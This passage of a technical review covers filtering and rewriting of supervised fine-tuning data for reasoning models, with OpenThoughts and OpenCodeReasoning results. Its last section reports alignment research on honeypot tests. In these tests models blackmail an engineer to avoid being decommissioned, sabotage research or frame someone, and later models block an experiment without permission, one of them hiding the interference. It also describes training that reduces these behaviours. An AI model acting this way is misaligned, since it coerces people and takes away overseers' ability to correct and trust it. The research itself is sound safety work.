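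More hard problems can also drop out each time a model trains on its own answers. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, found that the share of easy problems grew with each round, until solutions to hard ones had almost disappeared. With only one or two attempts per problem, three models ended up worse than after ordinary SFT on the original human-written solutions. Supplying a human-written solution for every unsolved problem reduced the damage, and it improved results when the models made more attempts per problem. This is fairly direct evidence that losing many prompts matters.

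Whether more attempts will solve a problem depends on why the first ones failed. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 26.5% of a set of mathematics problems on a single attempt and 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts. But *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always failed on about 18% of the problems in DeepMath. On some of these, it kept giving nearly the same wrong answer, which suggests an underlying error that further attempts would mostly repeat.

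Labeling unsolved problems "too hard" is also unreliable. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested four models on GSM8K and MATH, with six randomly sampled attempts per problem. The models failed every attempt on 5% to 8% of GSM8K problems and 29% to 44% of MATH problems. They then ran each model six more times, always choosing the most likely next token. One run was unmodified, and in the other five they replaced one of the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. Together, the six runs solved 10% to 23% of the previously unsolved problems, while the unmodified run alone solved at most 6%.

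Zhou and colleagues offer the altered runs as a diagnostic, not as a way to make training data. The model would also have solved some of the problems with six more random attempts, so the result doesn't establish whether altering runs is a better use of computation than sampling more. It shows that six failures are weak evidence that a problem is beyond a model's ability.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

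Each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right answer by luck. Suppose a model reasons soundly with probability q and otherwise still hits the right answer with probability g. The share of accepted answers that are lucky is

(1 − q)g / (q + (1 − q)g)

For a question with five options, g is about 0.2. Lucky answers make up 17% of accepted answers when q = 0.5 and 79% when q = 0.05. If the answer is a number that the model guesses only 1% of the time, these shares fall to 1% and 16%.

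More attempts don't change these shares, but they add answers to hard problems, where the share is highest. In the worst case, the model can't solve the problem, so any accepted answer has wrong reasoning. At g = 0.01, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one such answer. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, but they don't measure how often correct answers in their data come from wrong reasoning, even though some of their problems took thousands of attempts.

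Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, tried sampling more often at a higher temperature and got many more correct answers with bad reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working drifted into nonsense and the model stopped improving. Models trained this way were consistently worse than ones trained on a single low-temperature attempt per problem. The base model was GPT-J, which is very weak by current standards, so a stronger model might tolerate more sampling. A judge that reads the reasoning could catch some lucky answers, but it would need extra compute and make its own errors.

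### Giving the answer as a hint

When the model's first attempt at a problem failed, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the new attempt ended in that answer, they removed the hint and added the reasoning to the training set as if the model had solved the problem unaided. This takes only one extra attempt per failed problem, but it requires an answer key.

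On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options, adding hints raised the share of training questions used from 69.7% to 86.7% and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. Hints also helped early on with arithmetic. After one round of training with hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32%, whereas without them the model had to get good at shorter sums before it made progress on longer ones. On GSM8K, hints supplied only 0.5% of the training problems, and accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

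The model may justify the answer without working it out. Some of the accepted explanations in *STaR* merely assert that an option has the property the question asks for. A final-answer check can't detect this, because the model has already seen the answer.

Ding and colleagues compared plain repeated sampling with several kinds of help. Training ran over repeated rounds, and all methods began with eight attempts per problem. The model then retried the problems it had solved less than half the time, with either more unaided attempts, up to 64 or 128, or up to eight attempts with help. The help was the final answer, a complete worked solution, feedback on a failed attempt from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, or the opening steps of a worked solution. The table gives the share of training problems solved and the trained model's average accuracy on AQuA, GSM8K and MATH.

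| Method | Total attempts, Llama3-8B | Problems solved, Llama3-8B | Accuracy, Llama3-8B | Problems solved, DeepSeekMath-7B | Accuracy, DeepSeekMath-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight attempts only | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9% | 79.8% | 52.2% |
| Up to 64 more attempts | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2% | 91.5% | 54.0% |
| Up to 128 more attempts | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6% | 92.2% | 52.4% |
| Final answer as hint | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7% | 99.5% | 53.8% |
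| Full solution as hint | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1% | 99.7% | 53.7% |
| Feedback from a larger model | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3% | 96.9% | 55.7% |
| Opening steps as hint | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6% | 93.6% | 55.0% |

With hints, models solved more problems than they did with 128 extra attempts, using about a quarter to a third as many attempts in total. But solving more problems didn't reliably produce a better model. Showing the full solution brought nearly every problem into the training set, yet showing only the opening steps led to higher accuracy, even though it left out 10% of the problems for Llama3-8B. A model shown only the opening steps had to finish the reasoning itself, whereas the researchers found that models shown a full solution sometimes skipped steps in their own.

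Going from 64 extra attempts to 128 lowered accuracy for both models in the table and made little difference for two others. Answers that were correct by luck could explain this, but the study didn't check the reasoning. The most successful hints depend on worked solutions written by people, which many pipelines don't have, and the feedback method also requires running a much larger model.

### A stronger writer or a failed answer

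Using a stronger model to write the solutions raises p, the chance that an attempt passes. If p on a hard prompt rises from 5% to 30%, the chance that all eight attempts fail and the prompt is lost falls from 66% to 6%. Each attempt may take more compute, but the pipeline needs fewer of them. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL's results on MATH suggest that the writer doesn't have to be a large general model.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter model on 15,000 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. It reached 84.2% on MATH500 and 26.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 76.0% and 13.3% when trained on data it wrote itself. Its answers on MATH500 were also nearly five times as long, so the gain may come from longer reasoning as much as from better coverage of hard problems. Solutions from a stronger model may also fit poorly with the model being trained. Olmo 3 got worse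 when its developers fine-tuned it further on reasoning from Qwen3 32B.

A pipeline can also keep the best failing candidate, which requires no extra sampling. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the model then trains on an answer known to be wrong, and the pipeline needs a second scorer to choose among the wrong answers. The risk is greatest when the model makes the same mistake every time, because SFT would then reinforce it. *DART-Math*, *STaR* and the comparison of hints all exclude wrong answers, so none tests this option. Microsoft AI found that including wrong answers did little harm before further reinforcement learning, but whether correctness filtering helps at all is a separate question.

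Keeping a failed candidate is easier to justify when the failure is a matter of degree. In the earlier worked example, the best clean answer scored 8.2 against a threshold of 8.5. Losing that prompt could easily do more harm than keeping the answer, particularly since the scorer's error may be larger than the 0.3 gap. A model could also rewrite the failed answer, as Meta's model did for some hard coding prompts.

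### Losing topics when there is no verifier

A threshold on a reward model's score can remove whole topics, just as a verifier removes hard problems. Suppose scores average 7.5 for coding and 6.5 for poetry, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A threshold of 7 keeps 69% of the coding examples and 31% of the poetry. An equal mixture then becomes more than two-thirds coding, even if the poetry is just as good and the reward model simply scores poetry lower.

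Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *CoT-Self-Instruct* while filtering prompts written by a model. Their pipeline samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and gives the prompt the lowest score, presumably because an unclear prompt is likely to produce at least one bad answer. Score distributions differed between topics, so using a single threshold for all prompts shifted the mix of topics.

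They fixed this by comparing each new prompt only with others written from the same source prompts. They sorted existing prompts into eight categories, such as storytelling and programming, and made 5,000 pairs, each from a single category. A model wrote 32 new prompts from each pair, and the pipeline kept only the highest-scoring one. Since every pair contributes one prompt, the scores can't change how many come from each category.

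With this filter, the trained model's average win rate on two tests of general assistance rose from 53.9% to 54.7%. Yu and colleagues don't report the size of the topic shift or compare the two filters' effects on the trained model. Their pipeline selected prompts for preference training rather than answers for SFT, but in both settings the shift comes from reward scores that aren't comparable across topics.

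For SFT answers, best-of-n selection within each prompt avoids the shift, provided no threshold follows. If a pipeline needs a threshold, it can set one per topic, for instance by keeping the top 30% of each. Meta's rule for Llama 3, which rated the top quarter of reward scores as high quality, would favour some topics if Meta applied it to all of them at once. But separate thresholds will let more bad poems into the training set if the model really does write worse poetry than code.

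### When dropping prompts helps

Some prompts should be dropped because they are faulty. *CoT-Self-Instruct* also has a model write reasoning questions along with their answers. It then has a model solve each question several times and discards the question if the most common answer doesn't match the answer key. This removed 2,074 of 5,000 questions, some of them presumably sound but hard. Even so, a model trained on the rest by reinforcement learning averaged 57.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 53.0% for one trained on the full set. Extra attempts at a question with a wrong key could do harm, since they would eventually produce a solution that matched the error.

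The best-known evidence for dropping prompts comes from Xiong and colleagues, who compared rejection sampling with GRPO. They attribute much of GRPO's advantage to the fact that it ignores prompts with only wrong answers. In their version of REINFORCE, a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. If all four answers to a prompt are wrong, training lowers the probability of each without indicating what the model should write instead.

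They tested this by changing one part of REINFORCE at a time on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Removing prompts with only wrong answers increased the reward most, while removing those with only correct answers did little. Adding GRPO's step of dividing the rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt brought almost no further gain. Removing both kinds of prompt gave a method they called Reinforce-Rej, whose average accuracy was 28.5%, against 24.2% for plain REINFORCE and 28.4% for GRPO. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 56.4%, 53.9% and 56.3%.

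The harm from prompts whose answers are all wrong is probably only part of the explanation. Subtracting each prompt's average reward also cancels the training signal from these prompts, but in their results that change alone didn't improve the reward.

The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with *DART-Math*, because the two studies make different comparisons. For prompts with only wrong answers, Xiong and colleagues compared pushing the model away from those answers with ignoring the prompt. SFT on correct answers already ignores such prompts, so an SFT pipeline has to choose between leaving them out and finding correct answers to them. It is quite possible that skipping a prompt is better than pushing the model away from wrong answers but worse than training on several correct ones.

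Skipping a prompt can also matter less in reinforcement learning because the model may see it again later, after improving enough to solve it, whereas a one-off SFT dataset leaves it out for good. Xiong and colleagues also drew their problems from a collection of about 860,000, much larger than the MATH and GSM8K training sets behind *DART-Math*, so a skipped problem probably had many similar ones left in the collection.

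Even in reinforcement learning, skipping prompts has a drawback. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that identical scores within a group don't indicate how important the prompt is, only that the sampled answers offered no contrast. The chance that all n answers are wrong is still (1 − p)ⁿ. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, samples extra prompts and discards those with only right or only wrong answers, so hard prompts are again among those it is most likely to discard.

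*Reinforce-Ada*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, argues that a model may never learn to solve hard prompts if training keeps discarding them. One version of its method keeps sampling a prompt until it has collected a set number of correct answers, much like *DART-Math*'s Uniform scheme. Another estimates each prompt's pass rate from earlier rounds and gives harder prompts more attempts. The estimate starts from a prior guess, so a run of failures alone can't reduce it to zero and permanently exclude the prompt. *Reinforce-Ada* reports that its method outperforms GRPO and learns up to twice as fast with the same total number of samples.

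## Does keeping only correct answers help? OpenThoughts and OpenCodeReasoning

A correctness filter discards some prompts, so it is worth using only if the remaining answers train a better model. Several groups have tested this by training the same model on filtered and unfiltered answers. Removing wrong answers often helps little or not at all when a strong model writes long reasoning for a weaker one, even though SFT also teaches the mistakes in an answer. It helps more when a model trains on its own output.

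### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a model writes 100,000 answers and a verifier accepts 60,000. A developer can decide whether to filter this pool by training one model on the 60,000 and another on all 100,000. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness, because the unfiltered set is also two-thirds larger. If both runs make three passes over their data, the unfiltered run also gets two-thirds more training.

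Comparing the 60,000 correct answers with a random 60,000 from the same pool removes that difference. About 36,000 of the random answers will be correct, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing 24,000 wrong answers with right ones. But hard prompts have fewer correct answers, so the filtered set has a larger share of easy prompts. Its answers are probably shorter too, because models tend to write more on hard problems. Isolating the effect of correctness requires comparing right and wrong answers to the same prompts, of similar length and from the same model.

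### The OpenThoughts experiments

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build SFT data for reasoning. They chose how to do each step in turn, from where to get the questions to which model writes the answers. For each option, they built a set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the model's scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

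To test answer filters, OpenThoughts started with 63,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1, 16 per question, applied each filter and drew 31,600 of the answers that passed. The baselines were a random 31,600 answers from the pool and the whole pool. GPT-4o-mini judged correctness, agreement with the majority, language and paragraph length. The fastText filter is a simple text classifier that, for code, was trained to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's. The table gives the average over all eight benchmarks.

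| Answers kept | Code data | Mathematics data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Judged correct | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Agree with the majority | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Chosen by fastText | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| Eight shortest per question | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| Eight longest per question | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| English only | 40.6 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
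| No long paragraphs | 30.3 | 38.0 | 35.9 |
| Contains marked Python code | 41.7 | – | – |

No filter clearly beat training on the whole pool, so Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe. That decision is sound if the answers have already been generated. But at equal size, seven of the eight code filters beat a random half of the pool, and fastText matched the whole pool with half the examples. In mathematics, no filter beat the random half.

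Many of these gaps are too small to interpret, because differences of about 1.5 points can arise without any filter. The random halves scored 39.8 for code and 41.6 for mathematics, while sets of the same size, built in nearly the same way in the previous step of the project, scored 41.3 and 40.1.

The "judged correct" row is also weak evidence about correctness. GPT-4o-mini was given the question and the answer but no answer key, and it is worse at math than DeepSeek-R1, so it may have rejected many correct answers.

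The rule against long paragraphs did by far the most damage, lowering the score by 9.5 points on code data compared with the random half. DeepSeek used a similar rule when it built its SFT data. Removing examples with reasoning longer than 8,192 tokens from a set of 12,000 also lowered the average on four benchmarks, from 51.4 to 42.3, and a limit of 2,048 tokens lowered it to 34.2. Those sets were also smaller, which explains some of the loss.

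Other choices mattered more than answer filters. Keeping the questions that a model rated hardest raised the average code score from 39.7 to 43.0, and keeping those with the longest responses raised the average mathematics score from 35.2 to 41.9. Generating the answers with QwQ-32B instead of DeepSeek-R1 added 1.9 points for code and 2.6 for mathematics. QwQ-32B scores lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several benchmarks, including by 23 points on one set of engineering entrance questions, so a model's own scores are a poor guide to how useful its answers are for training.

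The number of answers per question made little consistent difference when the total number of examples stayed the same. Going from one answer to 16 raised the average for code from 39.8 to 41.3 but lowered the average for mathematics, with duplicate questions removed, from 41.7 to 40.1. Guha and colleagues chose 16 anyway because it let them reach 1.2 million examples with far fewer questions. Microsoft AI, by contrast, found that extra prompts helped more than extra answers.

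### The same filter at two model sizes

Filtering worked better on the project's earlier dataset. DeepSeek-R1 answered 173,000 questions, and 114,000 of the answers passed verification. Existing test cases checked the code, and a judge with a reference solution checked the mathematics. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* warned that keeping the failed answers could harm performance.

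Keeping only verified answers helped a 32-billion-parameter model. Guha and colleagues report that it averaged 64.5 with the verified set and 62.1 with the full set, with gains in mathematics, code and science, even though the verified set was a third smaller. A 7-billion-parameter model did better with the full set, averaging 45.0 compared with 41.9 for the verified set.

The reversal may be partly due to chance. An earlier model card on Hugging Face reports scores on five benchmarks, which average 45.4 for the 7B model trained on verified answers and 45.9 for the unverified one. The verified 32B model still leads, 68.2 to 64.9, but nearly all of that gap comes from the AIME contests, which have few problems. A larger model may learn more of the detail in its examples and so be harmed more by errors in them, but results from two model sizes can't establish that.

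The verifier's quality made a difference. When Guha and colleagues replaced the judge with Math-Verify, a program that extracts and compares final answers, only 83,000 examples passed. The model trained on them scored 82.2% on MATH500, while the model trained on the judge's selection scored 89.0%. The same tool graded both. The smaller set may account for part of the gap. Removing proof questions, which a final-answer check can't grade, also lowered the average score from 41.9 to 39.4, though with a standard error of 1.3.

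They also had GPT-4o-mini write tests for Python answers. A model trained on 16,000 examples filtered by these tests scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, while one trained on 16,000 random examples from the same pool scored 38.5. The model trained on random examples also scored higher on two other coding benchmarks. Tests written by a weak model may reject good code or pass bad code, and either error makes the filter less useful.

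### OpenCodeReasoning and the failed solutions

In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had DeepSeek-R1 write 445,618 solutions to competition problems from CodeContests, then ran each solution on the tests that come with its problem. About a third passed. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on all the solutions, on those that passed, and on an equal number that failed.

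| Training set | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

Filtering lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 7.1 points. Training on the failed solutions also produced a better model than training on the same number of working ones. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions came from harder problems, and they suggest that a model can learn from a strong model's attempt at a hard problem even when the attempt fails. They favoured a wide range of problems over correct solutions, so they did not filter the final dataset of 736,712 Python solutions for passing tests.

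Their explanation fits their other results. The largest gains from expanding the dataset came from adding new, varied and difficult questions. Models also reasoned longer on harder problems, so the failed solutions were probably longer and gave the model more text to learn from.

The experiment lacks a random sample of 151,251 solutions, which would show how much of the 7.1 points came from having a third as much data. It also doesn't compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem. It therefore doesn't show that training on broken code works better than training on working code. The verification was also incomplete. The problems had 193 generated tests on average, but Ahmad and colleagues ran at most 50 per problem to save computation, so some solutions in the "passed" set would presumably have failed the remaining tests.

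*Hint Tuning* (2026) describes the same shift in difficulty in a much smaller dataset. It compares training on 1,000 reasoning traces with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer, and argues for keeping the incorrect traces. The filter mostly removed long attempts at hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. Again, the two sets differ in size as well as correctness.

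*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports that the effect of keeping only correct answers depends on task difficulty. Correct answers alone gave better results on easy tasks, but including incorrect ones raised the score on the hard part of AIME 2024 by 1.66 points. That is less than half a problem, since the whole contest has 30. The developers still chose not to filter, because 88% of their examples were hard.

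### Training only on wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (October 2026) tested the effect of correctness more directly in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, then trained several models on the 22,222 correct solutions and separate copies on the 25,778 incorrect ones. On mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the original models. Average scores for science, general knowledge and code mostly differed by about a point or less, in either direction.

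The likely reason is that wrong solutions are mostly sound. These solutions averaged about 1,300 tokens, and an arithmetic slip may affect only a few of those tokens. The rest still shows how to break up a problem, carry a result forward and keep going. Yu and colleagues argue that a model mainly learns this behaviour from such data, rather than the facts in any particular solution.

They tested the idea in two ways. First, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on wrong solutions and tested it on the same problems. Its score rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on right solutions, although it might have been expected to repeat the wrong answers. Second, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on 444 problems that it could already solve at least seven times out of eight. It improved about as much as when it trained on the random 3,000. Learning the answers can't explain much of that gain,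 because the model already knew them.

That second result also casts doubt, at least in mathematics, on the idea that filtering does harm by removing hard problems. If easy problems alone work as well as a random mixture, a filter that favours easy problems should do little harm. *DART-Math* suggested that losing hard problems does matter, but it used models and solutions from 2024.

Adding wrong solutions to the training data helped less as the number of correct ones grew. Trained on only 512 correct solutions, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on five benchmarks. Adding 2,560 wrong solutions raised the average to 26.4%, but it also meant six times as much training.

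Even this experiment doesn't fully match the prompts. Both sets came from the same 3,000 problems, but the correct set has a larger share of easy problems than the incorrect set. If models do learn more from hard problems, this difference may have hidden some of the benefit of training on correct answers.

### When filtering helps

Filtering helps most clearly when a model trains on its own answers. In the code experiments in *Self-Verified Distillation*, Qwen3-4B got worse when it trained on its own unfiltered solutions. When it filtered them with its own checks, the best settings raised its scores on two versions of LiveCodeBench by 4.2 and 6.7 points. A stronger model's failed attempt can still show a model something new, but a model's own unfiltered answers mostly contain what it already does, so any improvement has to come from the selection. Strict checks worked only when the model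 wrote enough candidates for the problems to still have solutions that passed.

Filtering has another advantage when the model writing the answers is weak. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) reports a hand check of answers to questions about dates, in which 28% of those with the right final answer had faulty reasoning. With equal numbers of examples, training on answers that passed the hand check beat training on answers selected only for a correct final answer by 5 to 8%. The researchers also warn that a careful filter can lose its advantage if it leaves too little data.

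Filtering may also help with agents. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares training on all of a stronger model's recorded runs with training on only those that passed a verifier. On an easier group of tasks, the score was 56.0 with all 35,100 runs and 56.4 with the 25,400 that passed. On a harder group, it was 53.2 with all 7,100 runs and 55.4 with the 3,500 that passed. The reported uncertainties are between 2 and 3.3 points, so the 2.2-point gain on the harder group may be noise. Even so, filtering roughly halved the training data for that group without any sign of harm, the opposite of the result in *OpenCodeReasoning*.

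Some filters check the reasoning instead of the final answer. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a tool that checks, without an answer key, whether each step follows logically from the question and the earlier steps. Training on reasoning that passed gave accuracy about 3% higher on average than training on a random sample. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports a gain from removing the DeepSeek-R1 traces that most often jump to a new approach without following it through. Removing the longest 20% of traces did not bring a similar gain, so the improvement didn't come just from shortening the data.

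A filter that keeps only correct answers can also keep bad training examples. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two sets of reasoning that would both pass such a filter, because every final answer is right. In one set, the writer had seen the answer beforehand. Models trained on that set did much worse on tasks where they have to derive the answer, such as mathematics and code, but no worse on multiple-choice questions. This is evidence against using hints like those in *STaR*.

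### Weighing the explanations

The filters had many answers to remove, so the accuracy of the model that wrote the answers can't be the main explanation for these results. About two thirds of the answers passed verification in the earlier OpenThoughts data, 46% in the study by Yu and colleagues, and only a third in *OpenCodeReasoning*, where filtering did the most harm.

Verifier errors probably explain some of the poor results in *OpenThoughts*, where GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and wrote the tests. They are a less convincing explanation for the results of Yu and colleagues, who compared final answers with a key. The best explanation for those results is that wrong solutions contain useful steps. For *OpenCodeReasoning*, losing hard problems and losing two thirds of the data are both plausible explanations, and the published results can't separate their effects.

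An experiment that could separate these explanations would start with prompts for which the same writer has produced several right and several wrong answers, with people checking a sample of the labels. The experimenters would build four training sets with the same number of examples and tokens:

- right answers, with every prompt equally represented
- wrong answers to the same prompts, in the same proportions
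- right answers, with more from easy prompts, as an ordinary filter would leave them
- wrong answers in those same proportions

Comparing models trained on right and wrong answers in the same proportions would measure the effect of correctness. Comparing the two proportions would measure the effect of losing hard examples. A fifth set could contain the wrong answers with only the faulty steps repaired. If a model trained on it did no better than one trained on the unrepaired set, the errors would be harmless. Selecting the right answers again with a verifier that uses little compute would show how much its mistakes hurt the trained model. Using a weaker model to write the answers would show whether errors matter more when each answer contains more of them. Each set would need several training runs, because the results of similar runs in *OpenThoughts* were so far apart.

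This design has to leave out prompts that the writer never solves, because they have no correct answers to compare. Testing those prompts would require correct answers from another source, such as a stronger model or a person, and the change of writer could affect the result as much as the change in correctness.

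## Filtering answers or rewriting them: Anthropic's misalignment experiments

An answer that does the right thing may teach a model very little, whereas a wrong solution to a mathematics problem can still teach it useful steps. When Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in simulated ethical dilemmas, training on answers filtered for good behaviour helped only a little, while improving the answers themselves helped much more.

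### The honeypot tests

A honeypot here is a simulated situation in which a model can reach its goal by doing something unethical. The tests come from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. In one of them, the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) gives the model the goal of serving American interests, and the model can read and send a company's email. It learns from the emails that an employee named Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. The model can accept the decision or threaten to expose the affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account of the later training work, reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

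Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their main measure is a misalignment rate, the share of runs in which the model acts unethically, averaged over three honeypot tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%. Its pre-training ended before Anthropic published the tests, so its pre-training data could not have included descriptions of them.

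Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in Claude's training. Nearly all the alignment data for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chats without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar agent scenario, the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

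### Filtering for good behaviour

The obvious fix was to train the model on similar situations in which it behaves well. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypots, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers sampled the model's answers and used a judge to keep only the transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option. That left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens.

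SFT on this set lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right behaviour in a situation very close to the test.

The researchers also tried filtering by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning, and the result was even worse. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging good behaviour in such situations. A scorer with that fault can give higher scores to the wrong answers, and stronger selection then does more harm.

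Anthropic attributes the judge filter's weak result to examples that showed what to do but not why. Another possible explanation is that the filter changed very little. Sonnet 4 already resisted the test honeypots 78% of the time. If it resisted the training scenarios about as often, the filter accepted about 78% of its answers, and the divergence between the accepted answers and its usual ones was about log(1/0.78), or 0.25 nats. The limit for best-of-8 is 1.2 nats. Most of the training set would then have repeated what the model was already doing.

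### Adding instructions and then removing them

In the next attempt, the researchers kept the judge but changed how the model produced its answers. They added a paragraph of instructions to the system prompt during sampling and removed it before training, so that the model would learn to answer as instructed without seeing the paragraph. Meta had similarly used added instructions to improve the style of Llama 3's answers.

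Kutasov and colleagues tested several such paragraphs, on themes such as honesty, openness, deference to human decisions and admitting uncertainty. The best one combined these themes, describing an agent that thinks carefully about its role, works openly within society's rules and strongly opposes deception. If the agent finds a rule unjust, it argues for changing the rule but leaves the final decision to people.

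Training on the filtered answers produced with this paragraph lowered the misalignment rate from 15% to about 3%. The filter was the same as before, so the improvement came from a better pool of answers. Anthropic calls this step rewriting in its short account, but according to the detailed description, the model wrote new answers from scratch under the added instructions.

Two published excerpts illustrate the difference. In one, written without added instructions, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats is competing with another system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging it. The model refuses, but most of the excerpt discusses its goals and the rival's poor safety record. In the other, written with the combined paragraph, an AI that guards donor materials could falsify performance data. It explains that this would be deceptive and against the rules, then plans to record the problem,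 say openly that the decision criteria are flawed and raise it through proper channels. Both answers pass the gate. Because the scenarios differ, the excerpts don't measure the effect of the combined paragraph.

Filters discard different numbers of transcripts, so the sets could have differed in size. The researchers repeated some of the measurements with every set cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so size doesn't explain the gap.

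The mix of scenarios might explain part of it. If a scenario nearly always leads the model to misbehave, few of its answers pass the filter, and the scenario tends to drop out of the set, as hard mathematics problems do. With the added instructions, the model presumably misbehaved less often, so more of these scenarios would have stayed in the set. Cutting every set to 8,000 transcripts doesn't remove that difference, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report which scenarios remained in each set.

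They also changed the training prompts by adding a paragraph that told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Training on well-behaved answers to these prompts lowered the misalignment rate further, presumably because the model learned to behave well even under pressure to do the opposite.

Expanding the honeypot set from about 29 million to 85 million tokens also reduced the rate, to about 1%. But training on scenarios so close to the test makes the test less informative. The honeypot data did not improve results on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

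### Six steps to "difficult advice"

The researchers therefore built a dataset that looked much less like the test. In "difficult advice", the dilemma belongs to a human user, who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The model only gives advice. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the data in six steps, guided by Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave:

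1. Divide the constitution into sections that separate prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a hard problem of fairly high stakes, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Draft the prompt.
4. Review and revise the prompt.
5. Sample an answer, with added instructions that encourage responses in line with the constitution.
6. Review the whole transcript alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to follow it as closely as possible.

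Step 4 mainly makes the prompts more realistic. Under the guidance for this kind of revision, users should not introduce themselves by name, explain far too much background or write in tidy paragraphs. System prompts also should not claim abilities the model can tell it lacks, because the model then uses its answer to dispute the premise.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants faster defences against ransomware. Staff must approve any defensive action that could affect more than 10% of the network, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit for automated action to 20% or 25%. The answer doesn't give a number, because that decision needs people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It suggests automating small, reversible actions, keeping human approval for serious ones, and looking for ways to speed up approvals.

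Training on 3 million tokens of this data produced a misalignment rate of about 1%, matching the 85-million-token honeypot set. The model trained on difficult advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the broader assessment, ahead of the models trained on either honeypot set.

Kutasov and colleagues then removed steps to see which ones mattered. Without the prompt revision in step 4, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Without the rewrite in step 6, it was 19%, hardly better than the 22% before training. The first drafts were already written with added instructions that included part of the constitution, so access to the document can't explain the whole difference, and reviewing and revising the drafts must have helped.

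The drafts did surprisingly little, given that answers sampled under added instructions had worked well on honeypots. The honeypot set was about ten times as large, much closer to the test, and produced with different instructions. Any of these differences could explain the weaker result, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original blackmail test, but that doesn't rule out related failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put newer models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Five Claude models each blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs. They told the team every time, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers had searched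 for scenarios that produce such behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

### Why rewriting can do more than selection

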